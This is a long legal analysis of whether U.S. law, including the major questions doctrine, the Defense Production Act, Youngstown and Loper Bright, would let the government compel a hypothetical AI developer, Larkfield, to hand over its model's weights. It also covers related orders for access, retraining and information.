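In August 2021 the Supreme Court ended a nationwide eviction ban that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had imposed during the COVID-19 pandemic. The agency relied on a power to take measures necessary to prevent the spread of disease. The Court objected that the ban was unprecedented, that the claimed authority was enormous, and that Congress had extended the ban once and then failed to do so again.

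In January 2022 the Court blocked an Occupational Safety and Health Administration rule that would have required 84 million Americans to get vaccinated or take weekly tests. The agency's statute concerned safe working conditions, and the agency had never used it for a broad public health measure in half a century. But on the same day the Court allowed a vaccine requirement for staff at health facilities that take Medicare and Medicaid money (*Biden v. Missouri*). The government had long attached health and safety conditions to that money, so the new requirement resembled earlier ones.

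In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Court struck down the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt. A 2003 statute let the Education Secretary "waive or modify" student aid rules in an emergency. The government argued that such statutes exist to give officials discretion when something unforeseen happens. The Court rejected this argument, and Roberts did so again in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the tariff ruling, in a passage that only two other justices joined. The government therefore could not avoid the doctrine merely by pointing out that the DPA or IEEPA is an emergency statute. Whether the doctrine applies differently to presidents or to national security is a separate dispute.

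### Gorsuch, Barrett and what "clear" means

The justices disagree about why the doctrine exists, which affects how much clarity a court should demand. Justice Gorsuch treats it as a clear-statement rule, under which courts will not read a statute to do certain things unless Congress says so plainly. Courts already use such rules to protect states from lawsuits and people from retroactive laws. In Gorsuch's view, this one protects the Constitution's grant of lawmaking power to Congress. The essay *Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine*, in the California Law Review's online edition, describes his version as meant to "load the dice" against the executive. Amar (2026), in *The future of the Major Questions Doctrine*, defends Gorsuch's approach and hopes more justices will adopt it.

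Justice Barrett thinks the doctrine is part of ordinary reading. In *Nebraska* she imagined a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun. An overnight trip to an amusement park fits those words, but a reasonable listener would want more evidence that the parent had approved it, such as tickets left on the kitchen counter or earlier trips of the same kind. In the tariff case, Gorsuch objected that common sense cannot explain many of the Court's decisions. Barrett replied that she had never claimed common sense alone could explain them all (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

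Barrett's view seems to have more support. In *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources*, published in Notice & Comment, Max Sarinsky of New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity concluded that at least five justices, and plausibly eight, see the doctrine as an aid to finding a statute's best meaning. His count is partly inference, because Roberts quoted Barrett's *Nebraska* opinion three times and none of Gorsuch's opinions on the subject, but did not expressly choose between the two views. A trial judge would also have to follow the *West Virginia* majority, whose language fits Gorsuch's view better. That majority demanded more than a plausible textual basis and called its approach "distinct" from routine interpretation.

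For a weight order, the difference matters in a fairly narrow set of cases. Suppose a judge considers the DPA's text and history and decides that the government's reading of "allocate" is slightly better than Larkfield's. On Barrett's account, the government should win, because the judge has already counted the order's novelty as part of the context. On Gorsuch's account, Larkfield should win, because a slightly better reading is not a clear one. If the judge thinks Larkfield's reading is better, Larkfield should win on either account.

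The context Barrett would consider is mixed. The government could cite more than 70 years of orders steering goods toward the military as evidence that the statute authorizes this demand. Larkfield would answer that those orders gave the military a company's products, and that demanding the thing that makes the product is different in kind.

### Kagan's objection and the charge of indeterminacy

Justice Kagan, dissenting in *West Virginia* with Justices Breyer and Sotomayor, argued that the two steps had no basis in precedent. In her view, the earlier cases had only read broad statutes in context, and agencies lost when they strayed outside their expertise and when their actions clashed with the rest of the statute. She objected that the new approach, which she counted among "get-out-of-text-free cards", let judges label a case extraordinary first and turn to the text later. She pointed out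 that the majority did not seriously discuss section 111 until page 28 of a 31-page opinion.

She also distinguished broad words, which cover a lot, from vague ones, whose meaning is unclear. Congress often chooses broad words because it knows it can't predict what an agency will face. Government lawyers defending a copy order could use this distinction because the DPA is very broad about how the President may allocate, but it helps them less with what counts as allocating.

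Kagan's own test also poses some difficulty for the government. Directing industry for defense is well within the President's usual business under the act, but the conflict with the rest of the statute is harder to explain away, because requisition had its own title, which Congress let lapse. A judge who rejects the major questions doctrine could rule against the copy order on that ground alone. In the tariff case, Kagan and two colleagues agreed with Roberts's result without using the doctrine. Ronald Levin, a law professor at Washington University, found nothing in Roberts's opinion to suggest that the outcome would have been different without it. In *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*, published in The Regulatory Review, he also writes that he expects the doctrine to matter less than it once seemed it would.

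Other critics accept that courts should be skeptical of sweeping claims but complain that nobody can tell when the doctrine applies. The Court has listed many signs of a major question without saying how much each one counts. An article in the Cato Institute's Supreme Court review, *West Virginia v. EPA: Some Answers About Major Questions*, agreed that agencies should not pour "new wine out of old bottles" but faulted Roberts for skimping on statutory analysis and leaving lower courts with little guidance. Sarinsky reports that some lower courts have since applied the doctrine because an action was significant, without asking whether it was also new.

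He argues that most justices now require the power to be unheralded, to transform the official's role under the statute, and to have great economic and political significance. Justice Kavanaugh's dissent in the tariff case, which Justices Thomas and Alito joined, suggests that significance alone can be enough outside foreign affairs. Larkfield would prefer Kavanaugh's version because it would have less to prove.

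### Why the copy order looks major

Larkfield's strongest point is that the order is new. The government's nearest precedent is the 2020 order on masks and gloves. Like the mercury rule in *West Virginia*, that order relied on the same clause as the action being challenged, but did something quite different with it.

Novelty alone can't establish that the doctrine applies, because every statute has a first use and Congress passes emergency laws partly to deal with things it has not seen. Justice Gorsuch accepted in *West Virginia* that old statutes can apply to new situations, but he warned against using a law that Congress aimed at one problem to solve a different one. The government would argue that military supply is the same problem Congress addressed in 1950.

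The value of the weights also helps Larkfield's case, though less than it might appear. Wren may be the most valuable thing the company owns, and in his *West Virginia* concurrence, Gorsuch treated a demand for billions of dollars in private spending as one sign of a major question. Sarinsky thinks that threshold is too low, since $2 billion is a modest sum in an economy of more than $30 trillion. An order could also cost Larkfield less than the weights are worth, because the company would keep its original file and its customers. If the government stored its copy securely and used it only for defense, Larkfield might lose only military sales. If the copy leaked, a competitor could get for free what Larkfield had spent years building. A court would have to decide how much to count the risk of a leak that may never happen.

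Political salience points the same way. Gorsuch wrote that the doctrine applies when an agency tries to settle an "earnest and profound debate across the country", and that personal involvement by the President can be a sign of importance. The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic led to such a debate, and the President responded personally when the company refused. Still, people can argue fiercely about military AI without having a view on whether the DPA covers a file. If judges gave salience much weight, a company could also make an order easier to attack simply by publicizing it.

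The evidence from Congress is more complicated. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to give the Energy Department materials, potentially including model weights, on request for a testing program. Congress has not passed it. Larkfield could argue that nobody would need such a bill if the President already had the power. But one bill is much weaker evidence than the repeated refusals in *West Virginia*, and its sponsors may have wanted a routine testing program that the DPA would not provide. Other proposals are less relevant. Brookings' *The Supreme Court’s major questions doctrine and AI regulation* discusses a bill from Senators Lindsey Graham and Elizabeth Warren to create a commission for digital companies, which shows little about whether the military can obtain a copy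 of a model.

Congress let the requisition power expire in 1953, which is better evidence for Larkfield. The eviction case is a close parallel, since the Court there gave weight to the fact that Congress had once approved the measure and then let it end. But Congress acted on evictions within months, while it let the requisition power expire decades ago without any thought of software. Even so, an expired statute is stronger evidence than a bill that never passed, and it would appeal to judges who share Kagan's distrust of failed legislation.

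### Why it may not be

The government's simplest reply is that it has asked one company for one file. The eviction ban, the vaccine rule and the debt cancellation each affected millions of people, and the Clean Power Plan would have reshaped a whole industry.

But a court considers the power that officials claim as well as the order they have issued. In *West Virginia*, Roberts worried that the EPA's reading would let it force coal plants to stop making power altogether, though its plan did not go that far. Larkfield would make the same kind of argument. If "allocate" covers a copy of Wren, it would seem to cover a drug company's formulas or a chipmaker's designs too. The President could then obtain almost any trade secret by finding that national defense required it. The government could answer that having to make this finding limits the power. The EPA gave a similar answer when it pointed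 to the statute's requirements on cost and energy needs, but Roberts thought those requirements showed how many large policy decisions the agency was claiming for itself.

Litigants have tried to apply the doctrine to decisions about a single company before. Beyond Nuclear's *FRAP 28(j) Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2022), a letter to the D.C. Circuit two weeks after *West Virginia*, argued that licensing one private company to store nuclear waste was a major question. The antinuclear group lost there, but in a different case in 2023, the Fifth Circuit relied partly on the doctrine to cancel the same license. The Supreme Court reversed in 2025 because the challengers had no right to sue, and it did not decide whether the question was major. The government therefore has a stronger case when an order names only one company, but it could still lose.

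Compensation would also help the government. A paid order looks more like a routine military purchase, and it reduces the private cost that judges might otherwise count. But payment does not supply authority that the statute lacks. It might also draw attention to public spending, which the Court considered in *Nebraska*, where the Treasury bore the burden and the borrowers benefited. A license for one model would probably cost far less than the $430 billion at issue there, so this is unlikely to hurt the government much.

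The government's best argument is that Congress meant Title I to let the President direct private companies. Title I is the center of the DPA, whereas section 111(d) filled gaps in the Clean Air Act. Military planners also have a stronger claim to expertise in military supply than a disease agency has in housing. On this view, an order for a copy of the weights is a new use of a familiar kind of control, like the vaccine requirement for health workers.

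Larkfield could reply that reducing pollution from power plants was just as central to the EPA's work, and the EPA still lost because it had moved from regulating how plants operated to choosing which plants would supply the country. An order to serve the military first directs Larkfield's production. But once the government has its own copy of Wren, it can run the model without Larkfield, so it is no longer directing a supplier in any ordinary sense.

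A court would probably treat the copy order as major if it gave the government an unrestricted copy of a leading model with no payment and no end date. Such an order would be clearly new, it would alter the government's role under the act, and the claimed power would extend to much of the economy. The third point is the weakest under Sarinsky's test. A paid order for one copy, restricted to a named defense program and deleted afterwards, could well fall outside the doctrine. The government would still have to win the ordinary argument about what "allocate" means.

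### The other three orders

The access order in its plain form does not raise a major question, because it is an ordinary use of the priority power. If the government added that Larkfield's usage policy no longer applied, the order would be more novel and far more controversial. It would still concern a service that the company sells, so a court would probably hesitate to call the change transformative. The choice between Gorsuch's and Barrett's approaches could also matter most here, because the government's reading of the allocation authority is stronger than it is for the copy order but still not clear. If a court did find the question major, the order might survive under Barrett's approach but would probably fail under Gorsuch's.

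The retraining order is more likely than the copy order to raise a major question, because officials would be deciding which requests a model should refuse. If the DPA covered retraining, the President could presumably make a carmaker or a drug company redesign its products too. The government could respond that military buyers routinely set specifications, but they normally do so for companies that have chosen to bid, and Larkfield has not.

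The information order's reporting requirement is unlikely to raise a major question, because Commerce has long collected such reports and a report leaves the developer in control of its model. Inspecting the weights on Larkfield's premises is less familiar, but the statute expressly mentions inspections, which would help the government even if a court reached the second step.

### What clear authorization would look like

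Congress could authorize a weight order without using the words "model weights". Courts applying the doctrine ask whether Congress clearly granted the kind of power that officials are using, and even Kavanaugh, who would apply the doctrine widely, has denied that it requires particular words. Gorsuch's *West Virginia* opinion suggests considering the clause's place in the statute, the problem Congress was addressing, how officials have read the clause in the past, and whether the subject falls within their expertise.

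The DPA's old requisition title would have come much closer than Title I does to clearly authorizing a weight order, because it named the power to take property. Larkfield could still have disputed whether a digital file was a "material" and whether copying was requisitioning, but those disputes would have concerned the scope of a power that Congress had plainly granted.

Congress's renewal of the DPA does not supply the missing clarity, because there was no public practice of weight demands for Congress to approve at the time. General language about AI and national security would not add much either. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the doctrine would require new legislation before an agency could run an approval system for AI models. Such a system would cover many more companies than the copy order, so this conclusion does not settle Larkfield's case, but the drafting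 problem is similar.

A short clause could be sufficient, such as one providing that the President "may require any person to deliver to the United States a complete copy of an artificial intelligence model, including its learned parameters", after finding that national defense requires it and on payment of just compensation. A clause that only let officials "obtain information about" models would support reports and perhaps inspections, but to demand the weights, the government would still have to argue that a working copy of Wren is information.

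## Whether the doctrine reaches the President and national security orders

Congress has passed no such clause, so the government would want to keep the major questions doctrine out of Larkfield's case. It could argue that the doctrine restrains agencies but not the President, or that courts should not apply it to national security. Larkfield would reply that the order makes an American company hand over property inside the United States. If the courts rejected every statute the government cited, it might still claim that the President can act without statutory authority.

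### The President and the agencies

The climate, eviction, vaccine and student loan cases all concerned agencies or department heads, while the DPA gives its powers to the President. In September 2021, President Biden ordered agencies to make federal contractors require COVID-19 vaccination. He relied on the Procurement Act of 1949, which lets the President set policy for government purchasing. Appeals courts reviewing the order disagreed about whether it matters that a statute gives power to the President rather than to an agency.

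In *State of Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), the Eleventh Circuit ruled against the President's vaccine mandate for federal contractors. Judge Grant began with an ordinary reading of the statute. She wrote that it let the President direct officials only in using powers they already had, and that none of those powers let every agency base its contracts on workers' health. She then cited the major questions doctrine as further support, according to Morrison Foerster's *Eleventh Circuit Narrows Scope of Nationwide Preliminary Injunction of Contractor Vax Mandate*. A Harvard Law Review comment, *Administrative Law — Major Questions Doctrine* (2023), read the ruling as extending the doctrine to powers that Congress gives the President, and said scholars had overlooked whether the doctrine applies to those powers. The Eleventh Circuit kept the injunction for the parties that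 had sued but ended its nationwide reach, according to Justia's *State of Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022). The Fifth Circuit relied on the doctrine more directly when it ruled against the same mandate.

In April 2023 the Ninth Circuit upheld the mandate in *Mayes v. Biden* (2023). The panel held that the doctrine does not apply to the President's actions and would not have blocked the mandate even if it did. The Daily Journal's *On Major Questions Doctrine, 9th bucks other circuits* (2023) reports that Judge Mark Bennett, the Trump appointee who wrote the opinion, thought the other circuits were wrong.

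Biden withdrew the mandate, and on December 28, 2023 the Ninth Circuit vacated that ruling because there was nothing left to decide. The U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona closed the case eleven days later (*Mayes v. Biden*, 2024). According to Notice & Comment, a vacated opinion does not bind judges in the Ninth Circuit, but they may still find it persuasive. A California developer would probably sue in that circuit, as Anthropic did, so government lawyers would have a reason to cite the opinion.

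The Ninth Circuit later ruled against a president without relying on the doctrine. In *Nebraska v. Su* (2024), it struck down President Biden's minimum wage for contractors based on an ordinary reading of the Procurement Act. The panel held that the doctrine did not apply because the wage order was not a transformative use of the statute. President Trump revoked the order in 2025, and the Fifth Circuit withdrew its own opinion on the subject in *Texas v. Biden*.

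The case for exempting the President rests on accountability. Judges may reasonably doubt that Congress wanted unelected agency staff to settle great national questions, but voters choose the President, and Congress named the President in the DPA. Justice Gorsuch responded in his tariff concurrence that agency officials already report to the President and that presidents want more power too. Congress also finds it very hard to take a power back from a president who can veto the attempt.

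Trump himself ordered the tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down in February 2026, and Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett applied the doctrine to them. Justice Kavanaugh, dissenting with Thomas and Alito, also applied it but thought the tariffs passed. These six are the only justices who accept the doctrine, and none of them suggested that presidents as such are exempt. Roberts's passage had only three votes, so the Ninth Circuit could in theory return to its old position, but a trial judge who adopted that position would be taking a considerable risk.

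The exemption might not help the government with a weight demand. Under the current division of DPA powers, a copy order would probably come from the Commerce Department, which is an agency under any definition. To use the exemption, the government would have to argue that Commerce was only carrying out the President's decision, or have the President sign the order.

### Kavanaugh's exception for national security

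The argument for a national security exception has much more support on the Court. Kavanaugh set it out in June 2025 in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a case about the fees that phone companies pay to subsidize phone and internet service. The challengers said Congress had given away too much of its lawmaking power, violating the nondelegation doctrine, which requires Congress to give officials at least an "intelligible principle" to follow. Justice Kagan, writing for six justices including Roberts, Kavanaugh and Barrett, rejected the claim (Feldman 2025, *Federal agencies notch a win from Supreme Court*).

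That case did not concern national security, but Kavanaugh wrote in a solo concurrence that the major questions doctrine should not apply in "national security or foreign policy contexts". He reasoned that Congress usually wants the President to have substantial authority and flexibility in those areas, so courts would misread Congress's intent if they required unusually clear statutory language. The New Republic complained that he had in effect argued the administration's side of the tariff dispute in an unrelated case.

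He developed the point in his tariff dissent, writing that the doctrine rests on the separation of powers and a practical sense of what Congress intends. He thought neither justified applying it in foreign affairs, where Congress has delegated broadly since the 1790s and the Court has enforced the nondelegation doctrine only loosely.

Kavanaugh also relied on two earlier rulings, which he argued would almost certainly have come out differently if the Court had insisted on clear authorization. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the Court let the military detain an American citizen who had joined the Taliban, under a law that authorized "necessary and appropriate force" but did not mention detention. In *Dames & Moore*, the Iranian assets case, the Court let President Reagan suspend Americans' lawsuits against Iran, although it found that no statute specifically authorized this. According to a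 post on The Volokh Conspiracy, Kavanaugh had the better argument.

Roberts's reply was narrow. He accepted that presidents have some foreign affairs powers of their own, and that Congress may intend to give them latitude in many national security matters. But the government had admitted that in peacetime the power to impose tariffs belongs to Congress alone, and Roberts saw no reason to expect Congress to give it up in vague language. He expressly set aside "whatever may be said of other powers that implicate foreign affairs". A defense order under the DPA could involve one of those other powers.

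Gorsuch went further and proposed a test. He wrote that the doctrine "may speak with less force" where the Constitution gives the President a power that overlaps with Congress's. His example was armies, which Congress raises and regulates but the President commands. He explained *Hamdi* and *Dames & Moore* as cases of this kind. He thought Kavanaugh's exception was far too wide because it depended on whether a president was pursuing a foreign affairs purpose. He pointed out that climate change and the pandemic were both global problems, and the Court had applied the doctrine to both. Kavanaugh answered that nobody agrees on which presidential powers are "independent", so Gorsuch's test would produce chaos.

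According to Lawfare, these opinions reflect a deeper disagreement about whether national security exempts a president's actions from the doctrine altogether. For a weight demand, Kavanaugh would ask whether the order serves national security, and the government could almost always say that it does. Under Gorsuch's test, the government would have to show that obtaining the weights falls under the President's own power as commander in chief. That would be harder because the Constitution makes Congress responsible for supporting and funding armies, and Gorsuch listed money for armies among the powers he feared Kavanaugh's exception would let presidents absorb. The government would have a stronger case if commanders needed Wren for an operation already under way than if it wanted a copy in reserve.

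### An American company and property at home

Even Kavanaugh's reasoning may not extend to the copy order. He emphasized that the tariffs applied to foreign imports, not to goods produced in America. He also relied on Justice Robert Jackson's footnote in the 1952 steel seizure case, which puts internal and external affairs "in separate categories" and relaxes the limits on delegation only for external affairs. An order to copy an American company's file from one American building to another looks like an internal affair.

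The government would first cite *Hamdi* in reply, which concerned a citizen held inside the United States. Kavanaugh observed that most national security measures have significant effects at home, and his 2025 concurrence named national security as well as foreign policy. On this view, the order's purpose matters more than where the weights are. The government would add that Congress has already limited the DPA to the subject that warrants the exception, because every order under it must serve the national defense.

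That last argument would exempt too many orders. The DPA's definition of national defense includes energy production, homeland security and disaster response. If meeting that definition were enough, a court would have to exempt orders about natural gas pipelines and floods as well as orders about weapons. A judge attracted to Kavanaugh's view could avoid this by requiring a closer connection to military operations or a foreign threat. The government might have that connection for some copy orders and not for others.

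Larkfield could also use the history in Gorsuch's tariff concurrence, much of which concerns property. In *Entick v. Carrington* (1765), an English court ruled against the seizure of an author's papers because a power of that kind had to be "as clear as it is extensive". In 1786 another English court ruled for a man whose forks the Company of Cutlers had taken, because the company had broad authority to regulate its trade but no express power from Parliament to make members forfeit their goods. Barrett accepts that such cases show a background convention that informs a statute's natural meaning, but denies that they establish a special rule. The cases fit a demand for weights better than they fit tariffs, because the government would be taking a copy of something that belongs to Larkfield.

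Justice Thomas's separate dissent may also help Larkfield. He argued that Congress can delegate its power over imports to the President because importing is a privilege, but that it cannot delegate, even unambiguously, the power to make rules that deprive people of life, liberty or property. Read literally, this would threaten much of Title I of the DPA, and Thomas might well avoid that result. He also thinks Congress can delegate its power to raise and support armies, and in *Hamdi* he would have given the President even more latitude than the Court did. Still, Larkfield would have the property right that he found missing in the tariff case.

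### Counting votes on a copy order

No justice has ruled on a government demand for model weights, so any vote count is an inference from what the nine justices who decided the tariff case wrote about other statutes. The table is based on a hypothetical order under the Defense Production Act (DPA) to hand over a copy of the weights, with no payment, end date or limits on use.

| Justices | Position in the tariff case | Likely approach to the copy order |
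|---|---|---|
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | Against the President by ordinary reading | Would not use the doctrine. Probably against the order, because of what "allocate" means and because requisition had its own title. |
| Roberts, Barrett | Against the President, using the doctrine | Would probably use it again, but might make some allowance for national security. |
| Gorsuch | Against the President, with the strictest version of the doctrine | Probably against the order, unless it rested on the President's own military powers. |
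| Kavanaugh, Alito | For the President | Would probably exempt a defense order and read "allocate" in the ordinary way. |
| Thomas | For the President, with a separate theory about imports | Would probably join the exemption, though his view of private property favors Larkfield. |

On this count Larkfield could get six votes and would need five, but that support is less solid than it looks. Kagan has usually read broad emergency powers generously, and Gorsuch accused her of inconsistency for reading IEEPA so narrowly. Levin, in The Regulatory Review, found the charge odd because judges regularly read one broad statute more expansively than another when the contexts differ. He is right, but this also means that her tariff vote does not settle how she would read the DPA. Title I grants broad power to direct industry in wartime, and she might decide that Congress meant the President to have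 this sort of flexibility.

Her reasoning in the tariff case gives some guidance. She objected that the government's reading of IEEPA would let any president escape the limits Congress had placed on tariffs in other laws. Larkfield would raise the same objection about the conditions on requisition. The comparison is imperfect, because those tariff limits are still in force and the requisition title no longer is. Jackson would also look at the 1950 committee reports, which could help either side.

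The government could reach five votes by keeping the three tariff dissenters and adding two other justices, most plausibly Roberts and Barrett. It would have a fair chance if it ordered and paid for one copy of the weights for a specific military program. Barrett has said that clues less obvious than express words can show what Congress authorized, and decades of military priority orders might be enough for her if this one looked similar.

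But the dissenters' votes are not certain either. Even if an order is exempt from the major questions doctrine, the court must still apply the ordinary meaning of the statute, and Kavanaugh wrote that a claim outside that meaning fails even without the doctrine. He thought the tariffs were lawful largely because President Nixon had defended a worldwide tariff under identical words a few years before Congress passed IEEPA. The government has no comparable precedent for copying a company's most valuable file.

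In a footnote, Kavanaugh counted six justices who would not apply the doctrine in foreign affairs. But three of them reject the doctrine everywhere, and all three voted against the President, so his count is a better guide to how the justices would reason than to who would win. He also doubted that Roberts's passage on the doctrine is binding precedent, since only three justices supported it and the other three in the majority do not recognize the doctrine. A judge hearing Larkfield's case would therefore be wise to rule on the ordinary meaning of "allocate" as well as on the doctrine.

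An order under IEEPA would probably get less support. The government would have a stronger argument for the foreign affairs exception, but there is no foreign interest in Larkfield's property, and the exception would not change that. As Jackson points out in her tariff opinion, Congress amended IEEPA's predecessor in 1941 to let the President take ownership of foreign property for American use, but left those words out of IEEPA in 1977.

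### Acting without a statute: the steel seizure

If no statute authorized the copy order, the government could still argue that the Constitution itself gives the President the power to issue it. President Truman made that kind of argument in 1952, and the Supreme Court rejected it in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

The country was fighting in Korea, and the steelworkers' union had been without a contract since the end of 1951. Mediation failed, and the union announced a strike for April 9. Truman believed that a stoppage would endanger the troops. A few hours before it was due to begin, he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' own presidents to go on managing the mills for the United States. The case then moved very quickly:

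- April 8: Truman signed the order.
- April 9: A district judge refused the companies a temporary restraining order. Truman reported the seizure to Congress, which took no action.
- April 29: Another district judge, David Pine, ruled the seizure illegal, and the workers walked out.
- April 30: Pine's injunction issued, and the appeals court suspended it the same day.
- May 3: The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, leaving the government in control of the mills.
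- May 12: The justices began hearing argument.
- June 2: The Court ruled against Truman, 6–3.

The whole dispute took 55 days. Truman returned the mills at once, and the workers began a strike that lasted more than seven weeks.

Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the President's power to issue the order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. The government did not claim that a statute authorized it. The DPA's requisition title was still in force, but the government called it "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Truman relied on his general executive power and his position as commander in chief. Black answered that commanding the armed forces does not include taking private property to keep labor disputes from halting production, and that lawmakers had to decide whether to do so.

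Chief Justice Fred Vinson, dissenting with two colleagues, thought Truman had acted as earlier presidents had in emergencies. Truman had kept the military supplied with steel and left Congress free to overrule him.

Later courts have relied less on Black's opinion than on Justice Jackson's concurrence. Jackson thought a president's power depends on what Congress has done, and he described three situations:

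- Congress has authorized the action. The President then has the most power, combining the powers of both branches.
- Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend more on events than on abstract theory.
- The President acts against the will of Congress. Power is then at its "lowest ebb", and the President can win only by relying on a constitutional power that Congress cannot override.

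Jackson placed the steel seizure in the last of these. Congress had passed three laws on the subject, among them the DPA, and Truman had followed none of them. In 1947, while debating the Taft-Hartley Act on labor disputes, Congress had also rejected an amendment that would have allowed emergency seizures. Black mentioned that vote, and Justice Felix Frankfurter gave it great weight. Frankfurter thought that Congress had deliberately withheld the power, and that courts should respect that decision as if it were written into the law.

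Larkfield would argue that a copy order without a statute also defies the will of Congress, which let the DPA's requisition power lapse and put conditions on the seizure powers it kept. The government would answer that Congress does not refuse a power by letting a law expire. It has a point, because in 1947 Congress went further and directly rejected the power Truman later used. But Justice Tom Clark joined the result in *Youngstown* mainly because Congress had laid down procedures for such a crisis and Truman had ignored them. Larkfield could make a similar argument from the surviving seizure laws without relying on the lapse.

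If a court decided that Congress had been silent, the government would need some other support for its demand. In *Dames & Moore*, that support was a long practice, accepted by Congress, of presidents settling Americans' claims against foreign countries. There is no such practice of presidents collecting trade secrets from American companies.

The government's remaining argument would be that weights are closer to a weapon than steel is, and that the President must be able to arm the forces. Jackson's opinion makes that argument difficult. He was ready to give a president wide latitude in using force against the outside world, but not when that power was turned inward. He wrote that being commander in chief of the army and navy does not make the president commander in chief of "the country, its industries and its inhabitants".

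During an actual attack, a judge might hesitate to block a demand for the weights, whatever the statutes allowed. Suppose a foreign military had stolen Wren and was using it against American power stations, and officials needed the weights within hours to work out a defense. Even then, the emergency would justify only what the defense required, and Larkfield could offer to let government engineers study the model on Larkfield's machines.

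## Loper Bright and who decides what an old statute means

A copy order that rests on the DPA depends on what a few words mean, chiefly "allocate" and "materials". Before June 2024, Larkfield could have convinced a judge that it had the better reading of those words and still lost, because courts had to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. But officials still have wide latitude over some questions, and government lawyers would try to show that the copy order mostly raises such questions.

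### Chevron's two steps

The old rule came from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). The Clean Air Act required permits for new or modified "stationary sources" of pollution. Under President Reagan, the EPA decided that a whole plant could count as one source, so a company could add equipment without a permit if the plant's total emissions did not rise.

The Supreme Court applied a two-step test and upheld the EPA's reading, even though the agency had changed its position over the years. Under that test, a court first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the precise issue. If Congress's intent was clear, the court followed it. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any "permissible" reading by the agency, even if the judges would have read the words differently. The Court later explained that when Congress leaves an ambiguity in a statute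 that an agency runs, it presumably wants the agency to resolve it.

*The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025) reports that courts cited *Chevron* more than 18,000 times in forty years. Under *Chevron*, Commerce could have issued a regulation defining allocation to include the delivery of copies, and Larkfield would have had to show that the definition was unreasonable, which would have been much harder than showing that it was wrong.

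### What Loper Bright put in its place

Atlantic herring fishing companies brought the case that overruled *Chevron*. Federal law lets regulators require fishing boats to carry observers, and a 2020 rule made the companies pay for some of them, at up to $710 a day. Congress had expressly made three other groups of vessels cover such costs but had not mentioned the herring fleet. The D.C. Circuit found the statute unclear and deferred to the agency. Judge Justin Walker dissented, reasoning that Congress had shown elsewhere how it grants this power and had not granted it here. Larkfield makes the same kind of argument from the DPA's old requisition title.

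On June 28, 2024, six justices voted to overrule *Chevron*. Chief Justice Roberts relied on section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law under which most people sue federal agencies. Section 706 provides that the reviewing court "shall decide all relevant questions of law". It also tells courts to defer to an agency's fact-finding and policy choices, and the Supreme Court found it significant that Congress included no such instruction for legal questions. Judges must therefore use their independent judgment to find a statute's single best meaning, which is fixed when Congress enacts it.

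Justice Kagan, in dissent, denied that every statute has one best meaning. In her view, Congress knows that it cannot write complete regulatory laws, and filling some of the gaps requires technical or policy decisions that judges are poorly placed to make. The word "allocate" may leave such a gap, since Congress in 1950 had no reason to consider goods that anyone can duplicate at almost no cost. The majority answered that a court must still choose the better reading.

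The ruling left officials two ways to influence the result. One is the respect described in *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), which lets a court give weight to an agency's reading based on how thoroughly the agency considered the matter, how sound its reasoning is and how consistent it has been. Readings that officials adopted around the time of enactment and have held ever since get the most weight, but the court can reject even those.

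The other is delegated discretion. Sometimes the best reading of a statute is that Congress left a choice to the agency, for instance by telling it to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate". The court then determines the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency made a reasoned decision within them, without judging whether the decision was the best one.

### A separate question from clarity

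*Loper Bright* settles who interprets a statute, while the major questions doctrine concerns how clear the statute must be before a court will find an extraordinary power in it. The two are easy to confuse because both make it harder for officials to find new powers in old laws.

Suppose a judge finds both readings of "allocate" reasonable but thinks Larkfield's is slightly better. The government would probably have won under *Chevron*, but under *Loper Bright* Larkfield wins without needing the major questions doctrine. If the judge slightly prefers the government's reading, only Justice Gorsuch's strict form of the doctrine could help Larkfield.

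Justice Kavanaugh's proposed exception for national security would not bring back *Chevron* either. Mulvey and Pepson (2026) point out in *A New Age Dawns on First Street* that in the 2025 case on phone subsidies, Kavanaugh treated the end of *Chevron* and the major questions doctrine as distinct checks on the executive.

### Sorting the questions in a copy order

A copy order under Title I would raise several questions, and a court would not treat them alike.

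| Question | Type of question | What a court would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Are Wren's weights "materials"? | Meaning of the statute | Decide for itself |
| Does delivering a copy "allocate" them? | Meaning of the statute, though the government would call it a choice about the manner of allocating | Decide for itself, unless it accepts the government's label |
| Is advanced AI a "critical technology", which affects what counts as a service? | Expressly delegated, because the term includes any technology the President designates as essential to national defense | Accept the designation |
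| Is Larkfield "capable" of filling a compelled contract? | Finding of fact | Rarely disturb the finding |
| Is the order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense"? | Delegated discretion | Ask at most whether officials had sensible reasons |

The government would probably win the last three, and it has the better argument on "materials" even without deference. So the dispute over "allocate" would matter most, and the result could depend on how the court classified it.

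Government lawyers would point to the words that let the President choose the manner, conditions and extent of an allocation. They would argue that Congress could hardly have delegated more plainly, and that supplying a duplicate is one manner of distributing a product. If the court agreed, it would ask only whether the President's choice was reasonable, and a choice made to meet a military need very likely would be.

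Larkfield would reply that those words govern how the President allocates and do not let the President decide what counts as allocating. A December 2024 Sixth Circuit ruling, *Moctezuma-Reyes v. Garland*, helps Larkfield here. The court observed that the statutes *Loper Bright* gave as examples of delegation contain, besides broad language, words that expressly give the agency a judgment to make. The DPA contains such words, but they apply to manner, conditions and extent. Larkfield has the stronger argument, because on the government's reading the President could call any command an allocation, and the verb would set no limit.

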